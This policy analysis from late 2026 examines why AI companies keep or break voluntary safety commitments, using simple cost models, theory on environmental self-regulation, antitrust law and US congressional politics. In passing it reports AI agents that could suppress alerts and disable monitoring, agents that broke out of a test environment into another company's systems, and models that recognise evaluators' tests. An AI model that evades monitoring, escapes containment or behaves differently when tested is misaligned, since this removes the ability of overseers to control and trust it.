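There is better evidence that companies are separating their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. An ambitious promise that appears only in the voluntary document is probably harder to enforce under SB 53. But other laws can still apply if the promise misleads the public, and Bonta's suit shows that a state will use general consumer law against such statements.

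Regulation seems to have made companies promise to address a wider range of risks. OpenAI's legal framework covers the same four risks that the EU code requires. They include harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped the similar risk of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The code is the most likely explanation for the match. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the EU published the code, though it may have had its own reasons.

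The required subjects set a minimum standard, which is higher in Europe than in California. A company that had to describe only its "approach" to thresholds could satisfy SB 53 with a few cautious paragraphs. According to Ziosi, the questions that California still has to settle include how detailed frameworks should be.

Lawsuits may also discourage candour. Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The four nonprofits quote warnings by Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk to show that the companies knew the dangers. A cautious lawyer might advise executives to warn less and researchers to publish fewer incidents, especially since SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Other laws limit how far a company can follow that advice. Securities law requires companies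 to tell investors about serious risks, and the nonprofits also quote Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which says that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

OpenAI's missing risk tiers could provide a clearer test. If California penalised the company for not publishing them, SB 53 would allow it either to start publishing the tiers or to remove them from its framework. But removing them from the California text would gain OpenAI little, because it signed the EU code and would still need to define tiers for its European regulator.

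## When a company gains by keeping a voluntary promise

A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, but it can lose customers, staff and its reputation, and lawmakers may respond by passing a binding rule. The company gains by keeping the promise if these expected losses are larger than the cost of doing what it promised.

A small model makes the comparison explicit. A company keeps a promise when

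c ≤ d(r + ΔpL)

where:

- c is the cost of keeping the promise
- d is the chance that outsiders notice a breach
- r is what the company then loses in trade, staff and reputation
- Δp is the regulatory threat, meaning how much the company thinks the breach would raise the chance of a binding rule
- L is what that rule would cost the company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has promised to let outside experts test each new model, which costs it $40 million. If it skips the tests, outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing. If they notice, the company loses $30 million in business and recruitment, and the chance of a binding rule rises by five percentage points. The rule would cost the company $1 billion, so the rise adds an expected cost of $50 million. Being caught therefore costs $80 million, and a 50% chance of being caught makes the expected cost of skipping the tests $40 million,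 the same as the cost of running them.

If the company thinks a breach would raise the chance of a rule by only two points, the right side falls to $25 million, and the company saves $15 million by breaking the promise. The only change is in the company's view of politics; the tests cost the same and the AI model is no safer.

The threat of regulation deters a breach only if the breach would make regulation more likely. If Congress is certain to pass a law anyway, or certain not to, Δp is zero and the company in the example would risk only $15 million.

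The chance of discovery has a large effect because it multiplies all the other losses. If outsiders were sure to notice a breach, the company in the first example would be willing to spend up to $80 million to keep its promise.

The model leaves out a lot. Executives who fear a disaster may keep a promise that loses money, and tests may save more than they cost by catching an expensive fault. A company can also rewrite a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

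### Cheap promises and costly ones

The table applies the model to four promises, again with invented numbers. A breach that outsiders notice costs the company $80 million in each case.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance that outsiders notice a breach | Expected loss from a breach | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $2 million | 95% | $76 million | Keep |
| Log which staff open the files that contain the model | $3 million | 10% | $8 million | Keep |
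| Delay a release for a month to finish testing | $100 million | 90% | $72 million | Break |
| Protect model weights against a foreign intelligence service | $60 million | 10% | $8 million | Break |

A company therefore gains by keeping promises that are cheap and visible and by breaking those that are costly and hidden. If a promise is cheap but hidden, or costly but visible, the choice depends on the amounts. The log is cheap enough to be worth keeping even though outsiders can't see it, whereas the delay is too expensive despite being visible. A promise with almost no specific content, like the Dumfries House Principles, costs so little that outsiders learn almost nothing about a company from its signature.

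The compliance scores for the White House commitments fit this pattern, since companies scored far higher on public reports than on the security of model weights. But the scores are a weak test of the model, because they were based only on published evidence.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is a better test because anyone can see whether a framework exists. Most signatories published one, as the model predicts for a promise that is easy to keep and easy to check. Eight of the 20 did not, which fits the model only if they had little to lose, and that is easy to assume afterwards. Nobody outside a company can measure r or Δp, so the model is more useful for working out which changes would strengthen promises than for predicting what a particular company will do.

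### The theory of self-regulation under threat

Economists developed this reasoning to explain voluntary agreements on pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models an agreement that a polluter joins because a law may follow if it refuses. Such an agreement can be cheaper than a law because the polluter chooses its own methods and the government has less to administer.

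Suppose a proposed law with a 50% chance of passing would make a factory cut 100 tonnes of pollution at $1 million a tonne. The factory's expected cost is $50 million. If it can cut pollution for $800,000 a tonne by its own methods, it will agree to cut up to 62.5 tonnes. A government that cares only about the expected number of tonnes will accept anything above 50. Both sides gain from an agreement between 50 and 62.5 tonnes, but the factory cuts much less than the law would have required. If the law has a 90% chance of passing, the range is 90 to 112.5 tonnes, so the agreement could achieve more than the law.

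These invented numbers illustrate why a voluntary agreement can help or harm the environment. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) found that the result depends partly on the strength of the threat and on which side has more bargaining power.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because campaigning for a law is expensive, companies can head one off by improving just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a law would bring the public $50 million in benefits but take a $20 million campaign to pass, for a net gain of $30 million. If companies voluntarily provide $31 million of the benefits, a campaign could gain only the remaining $19 million, which is less than it would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public is $1 million better off than it would have been with the law, and the companies avoid the cost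 of providing the remaining benefits.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, increased. This measure does not fully separate the threat of regulation from r, because larger groups can also organise boycotts and bad publicity, which belong to r. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which self-regulation leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, once the cost of influencing policy is included.

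*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes a similar strategy, in which an industry shows legislators that it can police itself. The theory assumes that the public and its representatives can see what companies do. With AI they often can't, so a company may be able to prevent a law by making an announcement instead of changing its conduct. The pollution models also assume that a government knows roughly how many tonnes it wants to cut, but no comparable figure exists for the risk that an AI model evades its developer's control.

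The theory also needs a credible threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that some voluntary agreements are weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger. In that case Δp is close to zero, and only reputation gives companies a reason to keep their promises. This describes the federal position on AI in September 2026 fairly well. Duball reports that Trump opposed legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete and agreement on new ones "elusive". Companies may still face a credible threat from state and European law.

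### When one company's breach costs its rivals

One company's breach can lead to a binding rule, which usually applies to the whole industry and so can burden companies that kept their promises. The company that breaks its promise ignores the burden on the others.

In the example of the delayed release, delaying would cost the company $100 million, while breaking its promise carries an expected loss of $72 million, so it releases on time. Now suppose that five rivals would each lose $1 billion from the same rule. If the breach is noticed, the higher chance of a rule costs the six companies $300 million in total, and the first company loses another $30 million. At a 90% chance of discovery, the group's expected loss is $297 million. The six companies would therefore be much better off as a group if the first company delayed its release, even though that company would be worse off.

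Free-riding doesn't always destroy an agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that has to meet a joint target for cutting emissions or face a tax, and finds that some firms still have an incentive to take part while others free-ride. For example, suppose that meeting the target costs $120 million in total and the tax would cost each of six firms $50 million. Three firms can meet the target for $40 million each while the other three pay nothing. None of the three wants to leave, because the remaining two would face $60 million each and let the tax come in, and the firm that left would then pay $50 million instead of $40 million.

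This is less encouraging for AI safety. A factory can cut its emissions further to make up for a competitor that cuts none, but a developer that tests its own model twice doesn't make a rival's untested model any safer. If three out of six companies are careful, some risks might halve, but the other three could still cause an accident.

### Customers, staff, investors and insurers

Pressure from staff seems to be the strongest of the market pressures that make up r, because staff are hard to replace and can see breaches that outsiders miss. Amodei says that job candidates spread safety practices from one company to another. This is plausible, but he gives no figures, and he heads a company that benefits from a reputation for safety. He adds that the effect is stronger for the leading company, which is a problem because staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

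Staff can also embarrass their employers publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the race among developers threatened humanity. Later that month, according to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. The public learned of the staff's concerns only after the break-in. In the model, d depends on how likely staff are to speak out, and a warning that becomes public months late has less effect on a release decision.

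There is less evidence about customers. Amodei says that they sometimes push companies towards good practices, as job candidates do. But some customers object to restraint. In September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the leading developers, partly because they thought slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Four plaintiffs are not a representative sample, but their lawsuit suggests that a company can also lose business by keeping a promise.

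Investors could push Anthropic toward caution or speed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", which gives investors a reason to prefer careful testing. They also had reasons to want speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public while boasting of a total market of $30 trillion. Its shares rose in November when it paused the release of new advanced models, so investors evidently don't always punish caution. But a single rise is weak evidence, because investors may also have taken the announcement as a sign that Anthropic had unusually powerful models in reserve.

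Insurers have probably had little influence so far. Hovenkamp notes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that insurers often belong to bodies that set product standards, and sometimes refuse to insure products that don't meet them. They could do the same for AI, but they would need an accepted standard first. Anthropic has also warned that insurers may not be able to cover a catastrophe at all.

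### The race to release

Competition increases c, particularly for promises that could delay a product. In February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons unless it had the right safeguards. The company was days from releasing the model, and its competitors were hurrying to release theirs. Acting on a warning that late is expensive, even for a company that takes it seriously.

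In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging this "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a similar argument that September and proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators within a company, setting common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which is roughly what the model predicts. Embedded evaluators cost Anthropic some money and caused some inconvenience, but it could have lost its lead by slowing down alone. Amodei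 argued that if companies slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

### Why some companies ask for binding rules

A company that intends to be careful anyway may prefer a law to a promise. Suppose delaying a release to run the tests costs it $100 million, of which $10 million is for the tests and $90 million is business lost to rivals that release on time. A law that makes everyone run the tests would remove most of the $90 million loss. L is negative for this company, meaning the law would save it money.

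In the model, if L is negative, a breach that makes the rule more likely helps the company, so only its reputation and its own convictions give it a reason to keep its promises.

Anthropic has asked for progressively stricter rules. At first it backed laws that made companies disclose more, including those in California, New York and Illinois, because it was unclear what the risks would look like. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for models above a threshold of computing power to undergo compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

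Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable because many of the costs of compliance are fixed. A $20 million round of tests is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Amodei's threshold would exempt companies that train only small models, but not a new competitor trying to reach the frontier. But he also proposed letting the government block Anthropic's own releases, which is a lot to risk just to keep out competitors. Anthropic may well want the law both because it fears the technology and because it could comply more easily than most companies.

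A company also risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. This applies less to Anthropic, which supported state bills that passed and promised substantial money for its federal proposals.

Other people in the industry expect a rule to burden everyone. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China. For companies that share his view, L is large, so they should work harder to keep their promises, provided they think breaking them would affect the chance of a law.

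### A standards body modelled on the brokers' regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body of this kind in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the body would examine models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Within a week, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry.

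That plan stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised Trump against it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed it and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. By late September the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

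The planned body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself.

A body like this could strengthen promises. Audits and incident reports would increase d, and losing accreditation would be a clear signal to customers and insurers, which would increase r. Shared tests would cost each company less than developing its own. Accreditation could also settle who is qualified to do the audits that the 2026 Accord calls for.

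The comparison with FINRA is misleading in one important respect, because American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found that the AI body's enforcement powers had not yet been set out. Unless the law required membership, a company that disliked a ruling could leave. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, draws a similar lesson from finance, where he thinks self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

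Free-riding would also remain. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry instead that the body will keep open developers from competing or having a say in the standards. Both concerns can be justified, because a narrow membership leaves some models unexamined and still lets the members write rules that others may later have to follow.

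Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk suggested another arrangement, in which American and Chinese companies would test each other's models before release. Rivals would have a strong motive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a competitor to examine their best unreleased model.

### The antitrust problem

The most direct solution to the free-rider problem would be for companies to agree to slow down together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers.

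On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it.

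The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything, and Altman's reply was about safety requirements and did not commit OpenAI to a particular pace. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to a company slowing down on its own, as Amodei said Anthropic did when it paused in November.

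Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from July that would exempt developers that share information about threats. The exemption would help companies warn each other about attacks, but it wouldn't obviously cover an agreement on how fast to develop models.

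Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, thinks an agreement solely to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, because companies would choose the pace that earned them the most and courts have generally not supported such agreements. Courts are much more tolerant of genuine safety standards. They judge these under the *rule of reason*, which requires a challenger to prove that the group has market power and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. By this reasoning, six companies could probably agree on how to test for biological risks, but not on releasing only one new model a year.

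A standards body can still break the law if its members misuse it. Hovenkamp describes a case in which makers of steel electrical conduit packed a vote to keep plastic conduit out of a building code, regardless of the plastic's merits. Developers of closed models would run a similar risk if, without a good safety reason, they wrote a standard that open models could not meet.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete. This expert also doubted that agencies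 or courts are allowed to weigh safety against a loss of competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work.

Several experts suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. The three companies could ask for one before they launch their standards body. It would give them some reassurance about a government challenge but would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

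## Why governments have kept most rules voluntary

By September 2026, several leading AI companies were asking for binding rules, members of both parties in Congress had written bills, and AI models had broken into other organisations' computers. But Congress passed no law on frontier models, and the White House responded with another voluntary accord. New promises were easy to agree on because people with opposite aims could support them, while many people had a chance to block even a modest bill.

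### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this kind of policymaking in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials facing a complicated problem compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, try one and correct it later. They can't follow the theoretical method of ranking all the aims of a policy, listing every way to achieve them and picking the best, because information is scarce and people disagree about the aims.

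This lets people agree on a step while disagreeing about its purpose. In one of Lindblom's examples, liberals in Congress supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce unions' demands for private pensions. The 2026 Accord had similarly mixed support. Basu reported that Amodei, who wants to slow frontier development, signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks declared that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. To agree on a law that let officials hold back a model, the two sides would have had to settle whether anyone should have that power.

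The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964) that small steps work only if the results of existing policy are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Otherwise, he argued, officials keep adjusting a policy they ought to replace, and use Lindblom's theory as a respectable excuse.

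Frontier AI fits Dror's conditions badly. People disagree about whether past policy is satisfactory, but the problem has clearly changed since 2023. Companies were then testing whether a model might one day escape its developer's control, and by 2026 agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers. The means of dealing with the problem are changing too, since newer models often recognise evaluators' tests. If Dror was right, governments can't expect to keep up by making small changes to the promises of 2023.

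Lindblom replied in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that small steps don't have to be slow. Many small changes in quick succession can transform a policy sooner than an occasional big reform, because each small change provokes less opposition. For example, a rule that became 10% stricter every three months would be more than twice as strict after two years. He thought critics blamed small steps for failures caused by the veto powers spread throughout American politics, which can stop small changes as well as large ones.

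The White House moved quickly in 2026, issuing the order on model testing in June, presenting the voluntary framework in August, signing the Accord in September and agreeing on deadlines in December. But only the deadlines made an earlier step noticeably stricter, and none of the four added a penalty for breaking a promise. Lindblom's reply works only if the steps add up. His point about veto powers better explains what happened in Congress.

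### Two bills in September 2026

In early September, a law seemed possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Within a day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. A draft that apparently came from these talks would have given developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

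Two senators tried to pass a bill more quickly by *unanimous consent*. This procedure requires no committee hearing or recorded vote, but a single objection is enough to stop the bill.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, used this procedure on 16 September for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have made companies build a shut-off switch for superintelligent models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, a Turkish report based on The Hill, says Paul thought Congress risked killing innovation if it rushed to act before anyone understood the technology.

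Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had a more detailed bill. He planned to ask for its passage on 24 September, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reported, but made the request on 29 September. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have:

- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls
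- required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release
- required them to have safety plans
- required them to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department. He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws" and that the United States was in a race with China. Later that day, the White House released the text of the Accord.

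Warner told the Senate that he had pared the September bill down as far as possible, but it was still stricter in one respect than a bill he had introduced earlier in the year, because it more than doubled the period of access before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes the earlier bill as giving the National Security Agency access 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for companies that didn't comply.

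Under the June order, companies could already choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. Warner's bill would have extended this slightly, to 45 days, but its bigger change would have been to make access mandatory.

The two bills also had competitors. The table shows where the main proposals stood in the second half of September.

| Main sponsors | What the proposal would do | Position |
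|---|---|---|
| Kennedy (Republican) | Require a shut-off switch for superintelligent models | Paul blocked it on 16 September |
| Warner and Schatz (Democrats) | Require access before release, safety plans and incident reports | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Cruz and Thune (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Text unpublished | Talks had stalled |
| Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced models | Sponsors were asking for a vote |
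| Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat), in the House | Require published safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | No floor vote |
| Moran (Republican), Lieu (Democrat), in the House | Require a shut-off switch; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | No floor vote |

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban superintelligence. Senators did not expect his proposal, Kennedy's or Hawley's to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

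### Many ways to stop a bill

The Senate never voted on the bills, so the two objections don't show that most senators opposed them. Warner said he hadn't spoken to any senator of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act.

But the ordinary route has more obstacles. A committee chair decides whether the committee will consider a bill, and the majority leader decides whether the full Senate will. Ending debate usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The bill then has to pass the House, where the speaker controls the schedule, and get the president's signature.

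Cruz could have stopped Warner's bill at two of these points, as an objecting senator and as a committee chair. On the morning of 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz's own talks with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill, and quoted him as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Time was also short, because the Senate was about to leave for the election campaign. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

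The number of bills was itself an obstacle. Kennedy, Warner and Lieu all wanted some compulsory control over frontier models, but each had written a different bill, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none had a critical mass of support. Legislators who agree that a law is needed can't pass one until they choose a single version. A voluntary accord avoids this problem because the White House can write one text and invite companies to sign.

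Obstacles like these don't fully explain why most rules have stayed voluntary. An EU law needs the support of the European Parliament and most national governments, yet the AI Act passed. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to limit its rules for general-purpose models to codes of conduct. Timing helped the EU. The Commission had proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so negotiators could add frontier models to a bill already in progress, while Congress had no such bill.

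### After the midterm elections

In November, Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate. Neither the Kennedy bill nor the Warner bill had become law by early December. Both will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Belmore (2026) reported in October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, that Warner had promised to keep trying.

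The new majority makes a vote much more likely, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and set the schedule. AI has become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, promised to advance bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado sent both men a letter that proposed a select committee on AI and suggested considering a ban on AI that improves itself (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Democrats debating how to act fast.

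The election did less to improve the chances of a law. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and they would need 60 to end debate on a bill. Overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of both chambers. Their best chance may be to attach AI rules to a bill he wants to sign, such as a defence bill.

It's also unclear how much voters care about safety. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question doesn't separate fear of dangerous models from anger about electricity bills, and a member of Congress could respond to the anger about bills without doing anything about dangerous models.

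Companies seem to have taken the political change seriously. A month before the vote, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Companies therefore probably have more reason to keep their promises, because the threat of regulation has grown, even if a law is still some way off.

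### A president who prefers discretion

Trump opposes legislation that would restrict American AI companies. In September 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Johnson took the same position. After lunch with the companies' leaders on 29 September, he praised their principles but did not commit to any bill.

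But Trump is willing to have the government control AI. From June, his administration decided who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He has also boasted of the "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power the government already has over the companies. He resists rules that would bind officials as well as companies. Voluntary commitments combined with broad emergency powers leave him free to intervene when he likes.

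This freedom has drawbacks for everyone else. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging whether a model endangers national security (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Companies can at least plan their releases around a published rule.

Biden wanted legislation and Congress didn't pass it, so presidential opposition isn't the whole explanation either. Hickok and Rotenberg blame Schumer, who led the Senate in 2023 and held much of its work on AI behind closed doors. Open meetings might have built more public support, but secrecy was probably not the main problem, because Republicans controlled the House at the time and the public debates of September 2026 didn't produce a law.

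### Fear of losing to China

Johnson said in September that companies could regulate themselves and that under a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China". Cruz also gave competition with China as a reason for blocking Warner's bill.

Johnson's argument is much stronger against a moratorium than against Warner's proposal. A company could give officials access to a model while its own staff finished testing, so a 45-day period need not delay a release by 45 days. The delay would be longer if the government found a serious fault or if the company wanted to release the model as soon as training ended. Warner argues that the country can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). China's practice supports him to some extent, because its authorities check AI services before companies offer them to the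 public, and Chinese developers have remained competitive.

National security can also be a reason for regulation. On the day of the Accord, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that frontier models should have to be tested before release because of the danger to national security. He and Cruz both worry about foreign adversaries, but Hawley also sees untested American models as part of the danger.

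Nobody can say how much a given rule would reduce the American lead, because the size of that lead is uncertain and companies don't publish how long their unreleased models take to develop. This uncertainty helps a bill's opponents, because they can warn of a possible disaster if the United States slows down, and the bill's supporters can't prove them wrong.

### Dependence on the companies

Officials know much less about frontier models than the companies do. Merve Hickok, who helps run an AI policy group, told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage the consequences of AI. Three and a half years later, Trump cited the models' complexity as a reason to doubt that outsiders could inspect them.

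Republican senators who favour some regulation also want to start with the industry's own proposals. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, but he proposed that companies first work out which rules they could operate under and what penalties they would need. Lawmakers could then enact some of those rules.

It makes sense for lawmakers to consult AI companies, which run most of the experiments and have seen most of the failures. But this also gives the companies influence over which dangers lawmakers hear about and which remedies seem practical. A company can affect the result without lying, because it may know more about the costs of a rule, which it pays itself, than about the harm the rule would prevent, much of which falls on other people.

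Governments' lack of expertise is a weaker reason for leaving access to models voluntary. American and British government testers have examined frontier models since 2024 and found faults that the developers missed. They learned to do this by getting access to the models, so if officials can't demand access until they have more expertise, companies will decide how quickly they gain it.

### An accord in place of a law

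A new promise can make a law seem less urgent, as the theory of self-regulation predicts. Duball calls the Accord a stopgap for federal legislation, and Johnson treated it as one. When reporters asked him about regulation, he talked about the industry's controls and layers of review.

The order of events suggests that the Accord did not kill Warner's bill, although both events happened on the same day. Before the executives arrived for lunch, Everett and Gold had reported that the bipartisan talks were stuck. Two weeks earlier, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone. Cruz objected before the White House released the text, and Roll Call doesn't report him citing the companies' promises as a reason.

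The Accord may still have reduced the pressure for a law afterwards, because opponents could cite it during the last five weeks of the campaign. But it didn't stop Democrats from making AI a priority after they won, and its text leaves room for legislation. A later bill could copy its four layers and add deadlines and penalties. The new Congress will largely determine whether the Accord delays a law or becomes the basis for one.

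### Preemption since December 2025

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. Overriding state law with a federal measure, known as preemption, normally requires an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and a later attempt that year also failed. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the failure of the 2025 effort to opposition among Republicans.

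Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. In March 2026 the White House followed with recommendations for a national law. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Washington had new momentum but no plan for reaching agreement, and that Republicans were increasingly divided. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and a group of colleagues introduced a bill to repeal the December order, according to his office.

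The order has had little visible effect on the main frontier AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law, and the task force can only ask a judge to do so. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, California's SB 53 took effect in January as planned, and Illinois adopted a similar law. The order may have discouraged other states from passing their own laws, but there is no way to count how many bills it prevented.

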